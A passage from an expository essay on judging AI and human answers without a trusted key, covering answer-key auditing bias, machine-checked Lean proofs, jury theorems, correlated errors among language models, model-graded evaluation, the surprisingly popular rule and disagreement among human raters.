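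Huang and colleagues also recorded how experts and systems influenced each other on the hidden claims. In 22.4% of cases, an expert who had been wrong accepted a correct challenge. In 13.3%, an expert who had been right rejected a mistaken challenge, and in 2.8% a mistaken challenge misled an expert who had been right. In another 11.2%, the expert and the system were both wrong, and the experts corrected none of these errors. An auditor is unlikely to reopen a question when the label and the challenger agree.

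Some challenges to an answer key clearly improve it. The older benchmark SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The label is based on a Swedish study that found no convincing link between common variants of the gene and the disease. But the same study estimated that carriers of one rare mutation had about twice the odds of breast cancer, though with a wide margin of error, and other researchers treat harmful variants of CHEK2 as raising the risk. Labels can also go out of date. SciFact labels as true the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, but newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

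Correcting a key can bias it toward the system under test if only the labels that the system disagrees with are checked. Suppose a key is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and a system is right on 950, but the key has the same wrong answer for 40 of the system's 50 errors. The system disagrees with 70 labels, 60 of which are wrong, and an auditor settles all 70 correctly. The key improves from 90% to 96% right. The system now scores 99%, although it is right on only 95% of the questions. A rival that is right on 970 questions, including the 40 that the system and the key both get wrong, would score 93% against the corrected key.

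The remedy is to let the rival challenge the key too. If the auditor then corrects the remaining 40 labels, the rival scores 97% and the original system 95%. The remedy depends on having challengers that make different mistakes and letting all of them challenge the key.

In the *DeepFact* experiment, the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, supplied the challenges to the answer key in the second and third audit rounds. Most of its rivals had no chance to dispute the labels, because the maintenance rule calls for a new audit only when a challenger does better on the hidden claims. DeepFact-Eval then came top on the resulting benchmark with 83.4%, against 69.1% for the best earlier system, and it is unclear how much of that 14-point lead comes from the revisions. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates can fit the key to the habits of its challengers and auditors, and they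 plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

Medical researchers met the same problem when they evaluated a new DNA test for chlamydia against cultures, which miss some infections. To correct for the missed infections, they ran a further test only on samples where the DNA test and the culture disagreed. Alula Hadgu pointed out in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996) that this is biased in favour of the new test, because nobody re-examines the samples on which both methods are wrong. When Huang and colleagues applied the checker DeepFact-Eval to 188 SciFact claims, it disagreed with the answer key on 29. They audited only those 29, and the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. Auditing only the disagreements can raise the estimate but never lower it. Auditing a random sample of the 159 agreements in the same way would remove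 most of the bias.

The key also records only whether the published evidence supports a claim. DeepFact-Eval compares claims with the existing literature and cannot run experiments, so a perfect score would mean only that it had judged that evidence correctly. If the published evidence is misleading, a claim can deserve the label "supported" and still be false.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has a stronger standard. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on how long the proof is, who wrote it or how convincing it looks. If the proof passes, the kernel works properly and the axioms are sound, then the formal statement is true.

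Human review is slower and less definite. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-generated proofs. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, and some proofs were borderline. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

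A machine check can't show whether a formal statement means what people intended. For example, one theorem says that x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Someone translating it into Lean might write "natural numbers" and forget that in Lean these include zero. The formal statement would then be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and an AI system could submit a valid proof that it is false. Lean's kernel would correctly accept that proof, even though the original theorem is true.

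This is a practical worry for anyone who uses formal proofs as an answer key. Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An existing project had already formalised 50 of the statements, and Epoch directed AI to formalise the other 18. Those 18 passed an initial review, but Epoch warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain. Epoch checks submitted proofs with Comparator, a program designed to withstand deliberate cheating. Comparator can reject a false proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what Erdős asked.

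The need for such checks is growing quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians have to follow the whole argument of a manuscript unless it has a Lean proof, in which case they can run the checker and concentrate on the formal statement, the definitions behind it and any added axioms. As of 7 October, the manuscripts had been public for one day, and reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

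Reading a theorem's statement is much less work than reading its proof, but it gets harder when the theorem is about something outside mathematics. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) use Lean to check theorems about when a supervisor who sees only a model's text can verify its honesty. They point out that Lean establishes only what follows from their definitions, not whether those definitions faithfully describe real systems. To find that out, researchers have to observe real systems and judge the results against standards that no proof checker has verified.

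## When is agreement among experts evidence of correctness?

When people have neither a proof checker nor a trusted answer key, they often ask a panel and take the majority answer. For example, three radiologists may read the same X-ray, or five language models may answer the same question.

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out conditions under which a majority is likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his result for questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one judge is right gives no information about whether another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized panel is right increases as the panel grows and approaches 1.

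Take eleven judges who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right if at least six of them are, which has the probability

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 6 to *k* = 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from eleven. The sum is about 0.92. A unanimous verdict is much stronger evidence. All eleven are right with probability 0.7¹¹ and wrong with probability 0.3¹¹, so the odds that a unanimous panel is right are (7/3)¹¹, or about 11,000 to 1.

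The theorem assumes that one answer is correct before anybody votes, so agreement here is a test of correctness, not its definition. The theorem also assumes that the judges are equally able, which matters because adding weaker judges can make the result worse. A judge who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two others who are each right 60% of the time, because that vote is right only 79% of the time.

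### What shared error does to a panel

A secret ballot stops judges from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judges usually share evidence, concepts and methods. If a lying witness has convinced one juror, he has probably convinced others. An evaluator needs the errors to be conditionally independent, which means that, given the true answer, knowing whether one judge erred doesn't help predict whether another did.

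Suppose all the judges see the same evidence. For five out of six questions, the evidence points to the right answer, and each judge is right 80% of the time. For the rest, it is misleading, and each judge is right only 20% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the panel does much worse than it would if the judges made their errors independently.

| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
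|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 83% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 83% |

Adding more judges cannot make the majority right more than five times in six, because the new judges see the same misleading evidence as the old ones. Unanimity also loses most of its value as evidence, since the odds that the judges are right when all eleven agree are now only 5 to 1.

An evaluator might try to make the theorem apply by treating the misleading questions separately. On those questions the judges' errors are independent, but each judge is wrong 80% of the time, so the assumption of competence fails instead. The encyclopedia describes a general dilemma in which accounting for more of the shared influences makes independence more plausible and competence less so.

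Judges who discuss their evidence before voting are better informed, but their votes then depend on the same sources, so a unanimous vote from them is weaker evidence than one from judges who never conferred.

### Estimating accuracy without a key

The value of a panel's agreement as evidence depends on how accurate the judges are and how much their errors overlap. An evaluator can sometimes estimate the judges' accuracy from their answers alone.

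Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates from patient records in which several observers had noted the same fact and nobody knew the true answer. The EM algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's. It calculates how often each observer disagrees with that guess, then uses these error rates to revise the guess, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much, a method Dawid and Skene called slow but sure.

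Three judges and some algebra are enough to show why such a method can work. Suppose that half the true answers are "yes" and half "no", that each judge is equally accurate on both, and that the judges' errors are conditionally independent. As with a system and a faulty answer key, judges with accuracies *a* and *b* then agree at a rate of *g* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which rearranges to

2*g* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

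We define a judge's skill as 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the judge's accuracy, so skill is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for someone who is always right. The evaluator can then observe the product of two judges' skills.

Suppose the first and second judges agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The products of each pair's skills are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the first judge's skill, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so that judge's skill is 0.8 and accuracy is 90%. The other judges' skills are 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

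These agreement rates would be exactly the same if the judges were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the evaluator needs an outside reason to believe that the judges do better than chance.

The same ambiguity appears in a medical version of the method. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, used only two diagnostic tests as judges, but applied them to two populations with different rates of disease. The six unknowns are the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. Each population gives three independent figures, because the shares of people with each of the four possible pairs of results add up to 1. Together, the two populations give six figures for the six unknowns, if each test's error rates are the same in both populations.

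Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data from 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

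The match is reassuring, although those patients came from the same sanatorium study and the comparison doesn't cover false positives. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable when tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, so two skin tests were an odd choice. Both depend on the patient's immune reaction, and a patient who doesn't react may test negative on both.

Shared errors can make the method's results badly wrong. Suppose that, of the three judges with true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the second and third learned from the same faulty textbook. They are both wrong on 15% of questions, compared with 6% if they were independent, and their rate of agreement rises from 62% to 80%. Nothing else changes, but the same calculation now gives very different results.

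| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when the second and third share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The estimates now rank the best judge as the worst. When the first judge disagrees with the other two, the first is right about 68% of the time, but an evaluator who believed the estimates would put the chance at 2%.

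The evaluator cannot detect the error from the data, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates perfectly. A fourth judge with independent errors would help, because no four accuracies would fit all six agreement rates. The evaluator still could not tell whether the second and third judges shared errors or the first and fourth did. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) studied how dependent errors affect medical estimates of this kind.

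### Why kappa measures reliability

Researchers who use panels often report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two judges that subtracts what chance would produce. Its formula is

κ = (*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*),

where *A* is the share of questions on which the judges agree, and *B* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them gives each answer. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

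The correction removes agreement due to chance, but the remaining agreement can come from judges being right or from their sharing a mistake. In the example, chance agreement is 50%. The first and second judges, the most accurate, have a kappa of (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.48. The two who learned from the faulty textbook have a kappa of 0.60.

Kappa can also be low when both judges are very accurate. Suppose 1% of X-rays show a tumour and two radiologists, with independent errors, are each right 97% of the time. They agree on 94% of the X-rays, but since both nearly always answer "no tumour", they would agree on 92% by chance. Their kappa is only 0.23.

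Kappa measures reliability, which is how closely a second judge's answers would match the first's. When computed between a judge and an answer key, it measures correctness to the extent that the key is right. Disagreement between judges limits their accuracy just as contradictions limit a single system's. If two judges disagree on 38% of yes-or-no questions, their average accuracy is at most 81%.

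Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, measured kappa on questions that had no correct answer. They showed language models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Different models still agreed more often than chance would explain, with correlations as high as 0.35, so they must have shared some tendency that did not come from knowledge of the subject.

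### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A panel of language models from different companies is less varied than it looks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models answering 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% in the first collection, compared with 13% for random choice among the wrong options, and 60% in the second, compared with 33%.

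Models from the same company shared more errors, as one would expect. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes seem to become more alike.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, two careful people working independently may both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. But the cause makes little difference to someone deciding how far to trust a consensus, because agreement on a tempting mistake is as misleading as agreement that comes from shared training.

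On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper concludes that voting doesn't help. But finding the best model required the answer key, and someone without a key might do better by taking the vote than by picking a model at random.

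The same paper notes that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and infers that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. When *n* forecasts have equally large errors and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, averaging the forecasts reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

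The correlation of 0.77 may partly reflect surprises that nobody could have predicted, because an event's outcome affects every forecaster's error. Two people who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if they work independently. The comparison with people is therefore fair only if the human studies used similar questions.

### Does polling models help?

To test whether voting makes answers more accurate, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert subjects and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. They combined the votes in several ways, including a simple majority and a vote weighted by stated confidence. No method consistently did better than a single answer, and on future events all of them did about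 as well as guessing. More sampling added little variety, and raising the temperature setting from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer on only 2.9% of questions.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports the opposite result on different material. One model generated several candidate answers to each question, and a panel of models from other families chose among them by consensus. This was the best method on all seven benchmarks, apart from a hypothetical selector given the correct answers. It matched that selector on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With another model generating the candidates, consensus beat choosing that model's most common answer by 20 percentage points on the AIME, but by only 3.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

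The number of possible answers largely explains the difference. Suppose two models, each right 70% of the time with independent errors, give the same answer. On a yes-or-no question, the odds that they are right are 0.49 to 0.09, or about 5 to 1. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the models' errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong numbers, the odds would be over 5,000 to 1. Real mistakes cluster more than this, but *LLMs as a Jury* found that the rate of shared error that consensus cannot remove was near zero in competition mathematics, 3% on difficult science questions and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

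Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to programs that can check the answers. The jury results suggest that agreement can also help without such a program, since the panel had none. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to agreement on an unusual number than to agreement on "yes".

Models that can see one another's answers may also agree because they copy each other. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared simulated groups with real discussions of a well-known puzzle and found more agreement among the models than among the people. When the researchers hid the other members' answers, consensus collapsed for models in chat mode. Models in reasoning mode still mostly agreed, probably because they recognised the puzzle. The researchers then changed the puzzle's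 wording and details but kept its logic, so that models could not rely on a memorised answer. The reasoning models still agreed almost completely, but their answers were mostly wrong.

### Models as judges of other models

Evaluators increasingly use one language model to mark another's answers, and shared errors distort these marks in a predictable way. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on the other 40 questions. Both are wrong on 20 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge accepts 12 wrong answers and gives the model 72 marks. A stronger model is right on all the judge's 80 and on 10 more. The judge rejects those 10 correct answers but, at the same 60% rate, accepts 6 of the model's 10 wrong ones, so the model gets 86 marks and the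 measured gap between the two models is 14 marks instead of 30.

Kim and colleagues found in real results that judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend using questions with known answers to correct each judge's error rates for each model.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. They treated each model's rating minus the human rating as the model's error. These errors had a correlation of roughly 0.65 across models.

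That figure is hard to interpret, because a mistake in the human rating affects every model's measured "error". If the human and the models made independent errors of the same size, the differences between the models' ratings and the human's would have a correlation of 0.5, even though no two models shared a mistake. The models may well have shared some errors here too, but a single set of human ratings cannot show how many. Having several recruiters independently rate the same pairs would give a better idea.

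### Finding the answer when the majority is wrong

When a majority shares a mistake, all the methods so far tend to favour its answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that can overturn such a majority. People answer the question and predict how others will answer. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

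Their example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people answered yes, presumably because Philadelphia is large and famous, and expected nearly everyone to agree. A minority knew that the capital is Harrisburg and expected to be outvoted. On average, people therefore predicted a larger "yes" vote than there was, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Two imaginary worlds illustrate why this works. In the first, Philadelphia is not the capital and 60% of people vote yes. In the second, it is the capital and 90% vote yes. People know these percentages but not which world they are in, so they all predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is lower than they predict in the first world and higher in the second, so in both worlds the correct answer gets more votes than people predict.

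Suppose everyone starts out thinking the two worlds are equally likely and then treats their own opinion as evidence. A yes voter puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and so predicts 78% "yes" votes. A no voter puts it at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and so predicts 66%.

| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Actual "yes" votes | 60% | 90% |
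| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 73% | 77% |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Weighting votes by confidence cannot always identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues constructed two cases in which ideally rational people cast the same votes with the same confidence, but the correct answers were opposite. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence gives the same answer in both cases, so it cannot get both right.

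They tested their rule on 490 items, covering American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of twentieth-century artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On most general-knowledge items, people's average prediction was close to an even split, which gave the rule little information.

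A group can do worse than its members, as it did with the artworks. Most art sells cheaply, so everyone who is unsure guesses low, and a vote counts this shared assumption once for each person. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a high valuation needed only about a quarter of the votes.

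These results are good, but Prelec and colleagues prove only that the rule selects the best answer given the evidence available to the respondents. They point out that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. They recommend the rule for questions that nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy, but they could test it only on questions with known answers.

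The rule also assumes that people have a reasonable idea of how others would vote in each possible world. Suppose 15% of a crowd believe that the Moon landings were faked, and they expect 30% of people to agree with them, while everyone else expects 5%. The average prediction is about 9%, so "faked" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it, even though the belief is an unexpectedly common error rather than expert knowledge.

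### Paying for honest answers

People may not answer honestly, particularly if they care which answer wins. In 2004 Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that uses the same two questions. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that this method is meant to set payments that encourage honesty, whereas the later rule is meant to find the correct answer.

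A respondent's score has two parts. One is a penalty for inaccurate predictions of how others will answer. The other is

ln(share of people who gave the respondent's answer / average share that people predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric mean. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half the respondents give an answer for which people had predicted 25%. Everyone who gave it earns ln 2, or about 0.69.

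Answering honestly raises a person's expected score because people take their own opinion as a sign of what others think. People who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than others think it is, so they expect others to underestimate it. In the Philadelphia example, if the crowd is large and honest, a person who believes the answer is no can expect this part of the score to be 0.17 for answering no and −0.12 for answering yes. A person who believes the answer is yes can expect 0.02 for answering yes and −0.33 for answering no.

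That holds only if everyone else is honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that respondents can also settle into dishonest patterns that are rewarded at least as well. The method also assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities before considering their own opinion. The truth serum makes this assumption easy to check, but according to the paper, no known study has reported doing so.

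Group size also matters. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models, cites a case with three respondents in which the method fails to reward honesty. The paper's experiments score 64 responses at a time and keep predictions away from 0% and 100%, because a single prediction of 0% can make a score infinitely bad. Even when the method works perfectly, it rewards a crowd that sincerely but wrongly believes Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania for saying so.

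Language models may also lack the informed minority that the surprisingly popular rule needs. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues included the rule in their test of 125 votes and found that models predicted one another's answers better than they identified the truth. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam's makers had screened out questions that leading models could already answer, which may explain why the models' shared beliefs were so often wrong. On the other benchmarks, the reversed rule did no better than guessing, so an evaluator would need an answer key to know when to reverse the rule.

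## What is the correct answer when competent people disagree?

Condorcet's theorem and the surprisingly popular rule both assume that one answer is correct and everyone who disagrees is mistaken. That is true for the capital of Pennsylvania, but less obviously true when 100 people read a remark carefully and 60 say it is offensive while 40 say it is not.

### Why people disagree

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. If a rater knows that "learn" is a verb but clicks "noun" by accident, there is still one correct answer, and she would probably give it if asked again.

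Competent people can disagree without making a mistake when they lack information. Suppose someone scrawls a digit that half of all readers take for a 4 and half for a 9. Nobody can tell from the image alone which digit the writer meant, but the writer did mean one of them, so there is still one correct answer.

Competent people may disagree because the question is unclear. Two people who agree on a curry's temperature and how much chilli it contains can give different answers to "Is it hot?" *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task ambiguous if it lacks linguistic or cultural context, and vague if it doesn't fully define the property that people are rating, such as "toxicity". An ambiguous question usually has a correct answer for each reading. A vague question has correct answers in clear cases, but a borderline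 case has none until somebody defines the property more exactly.

People may also disagree because they have different values or standards. Two editors can agree on what a joke about a religion means and whom it upset, yet disagree about whether it is offensive because only one of them thinks religions deserve protection from ridicule. Philosophers dispute whether such a question has one correct answer.

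An evaluator can't tell from the votes alone which of these causes is at work, but can ask the same people again, supply context, define the terms and see how much disagreement is left. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models a rater's view of an item as μ + δ, where μ is the value that raters share and δ is this rater's personal departure from it. The recorded rating can also include error in expressing that view. If the shared value for a remark is 6 out of 10 and Maria's departure is +2, her view is 8, though she may click 7 when she is tired. Repeated ratings from Maria would help separate her view from these errors.

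*Labels have Human Values* (2026) estimates how much disagreement comes from values by grouping raters by their inferred values and calculating the fraction by which the entropy of the labels falls within the groups. A score of 1 means the grouping accounts for all the disagreement, and 0 means it accounts for none. Suppose the 100 raters form two groups of 50, and 45 people in one group and 15 in the other call the remark offensive. The score is about 0.30, so most of the disagreement lies within the groups. On one dataset, the paper found that the score rose as the descriptions of raters' social and cultural backgrounds became richer. Such increases can be misleading, because smaller groups agree more by chance, and a group of one cannot disagree at all.

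Mistakes seem to explain only a minority of disagreements, at least when people compare language models' replies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of such comparisons, in which people disagreed on over 30% of the examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those examples.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Evaluators usually reduce several people's labels to one, often by majority vote. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that this discards useful information. She calls differences between plausible labels, as opposed to errors, "human label variation" rather than "disagreement", which implies that the views cannot all be correct. She recommends that researchers publish every rater's label and compare a system's output with the whole distribution, known as a soft label, such as 60% "offensive" and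 40% "not offensive".

When competent people disagree, calibration has a different meaning. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) call a system calibrated on an item if the probability it gives each label equals the probability that a person would choose that label. Ordinary calibration requires many items, but this kind can be measured on a single item because many people can label it. Baan and colleagues measure the error by adding up the absolute differences between the two distributions and halving the total. If 60 of 100 people choose one label for a remark and 40 choose the other, a system that gives those labels 90% and 10% has an error of (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30.

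A system that says 60% has no error at all. It has predicted the raters perfectly, but it has not said whether the remark is offensive. A figure of 60% could answer any of these questions, and it is a good answer to only one of them:

| Question | Reasonable answer, given 60 votes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Would a randomly chosen person call the remark offensive? | About 60% |
| Would most people call it offensive? | About 98% likely |
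| Is it offensive? | The votes alone don't settle this |

(The 98% assumes that the raters are a random sample of a large population about which nothing else is known.)

Baan and colleagues showed what happens when an evaluator confuses these questions. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its items come from older datasets in which at most three of five people had agreed on a label. They compared RoBERTa, a language model trained for this task, with an imaginary oracle that gives the exact share of people who chose each label.

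| Predictor | Matches the majority label | Calibration error (ECE) against the majority label | Average distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The oracle always picks the majority's label, but its average confidence is only 75%, so the usual measure makes it look worse calibrated than RoBERTa. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's measured error but hardly improved its predictions of what people would say. Baan and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not measure calibration against a majority label when people inherently disagree. This is good advice if the confidence is meant to describe people's judgements. But the oracle's score makes sense, because anyone who knows that 60 of 100 people said yes should be certain which answer won the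 vote.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps the usual measure but replaces the majority label with the label of a randomly drawn rater. A system that assigns 60% probability to a label for remarks like this one is then right 60% of the time, and the oracle is calibrated. Matching only the amount of disagreement is not enough. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that a system that predicts 80% "yes" when the true share is 20% gets the variance right, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8, but predicts the wrong majority.

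The distribution also depends on who the raters are. Suppose 70% of younger people and 20% of older people would call the remark offensive. A panel of 80 younger and 20 older people gives 56 + 4 = 60 votes for "offensive", but a panel of 50 each gives 45, so the majority answer changes even though each group's views stay the same. If a system can predict how individual raters will answer, an evaluator can recalculate the result for any mix of raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that tested this ability separately from predicting the overall distribution.

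Models are still imperfect at both. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), their predicted distributions were further from the real ones on items where raters disagreed more, although telling the model which rater it was predicting helped considerably. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared a content-moderation model's confidence with the fraction of raters who chose each label and found poor calibration, which a standard correction only partly fixed.

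### Majority labels against distributions

Using the whole distribution of labels changes the results in some cases but not others. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) tested image classifiers on handwritten digits that people had relabelled, and measured accuracy as agreement with the most common new label. By this measure, accuracy fell by about 23–32% for classifiers trained on synthetic targets. For those trained on human labels, it rose by up to about 14% on undisputed images and by about 5–11% on disputed ones. On MNIST, the standard collection of digits, nearly all the benefit of the new labels came from the spread of people's answers, because the original labels were already reliable.

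By contrast, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found the same pattern under both kinds of scoring. It used four base models to compare hate-speech classifiers trained on a language model's labels with those trained on people's labels. The language model's labels gave better results on three of the four models, whether the reference was the majority label or a distribution that reflected how far raters agreed.

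Majority labels can also make a system look more human than it is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models generally agreed more with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders. This can happen just because voting removes some individual mistakes. If a question has a correct answer and three coders are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, their majority is right 90% of the time. A model that is also right 90% of the time agrees with a single coder on 74% of questions and with the majority on 82%. For a fair comparison, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets one person aside and scores both that person and the model against the remaining two.

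### When several ratings are defensible

Even a full distribution of votes can hide what people think, because most rating tasks make each person pick one option, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. They propose asking instead for a response set, meaning every option the rater finds reasonable. Someone who thinks the remark could fairly be called either offensive or not offensive would then tick both.

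If the 40 people who said "not offensive" were all certain, then 60% of raters consider "offensive" a reasonable label. If half of those 40 thought both labels were reasonable, the figure is 80%. The forced-choice votes are identical in both cases, but a website that removes remarks when at least 70% of people find "offensive" reasonable would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets from such votes unless the task specifies how raters should answer when several options seem reasonable. A clearly defined "maybe" option would do this.

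This matters when evaluators choose a language model to replace human raters. A person and a model may both accept either of two ratings as reasonable, but if the person picks "no" and the model picks "yes", forced choice counts this as a disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues asked each model to rate every item ten times in each format. In a task on the fluency of summaries, models also accepted "fluent" as reasonable for about 10% to 53% of their "not fluent" choices, depending on the model.

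In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual method chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In a toxicity task from an earlier version, which covered eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets but came seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

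However, no human raters supplied response sets for these experiments. Guerdan and colleagues calculated them from the forced-choice votes under a range of assumptions about how many people had found both options reasonable. The proof does not depend on those assumptions, but the size of the losses does. In the simulations, 100 items rated in both formats recovered most of the benefit, so a small number of real response sets may be enough. Response sets would still record only what people find reasonable, which can include false answers.

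### One fact, many standards or no fact

Suppose an evaluator has corrected careless mistakes, supplied the context and defined the terms, and people still split 60 to 40 over the remark. The evaluator's next step depends on the kind of question.

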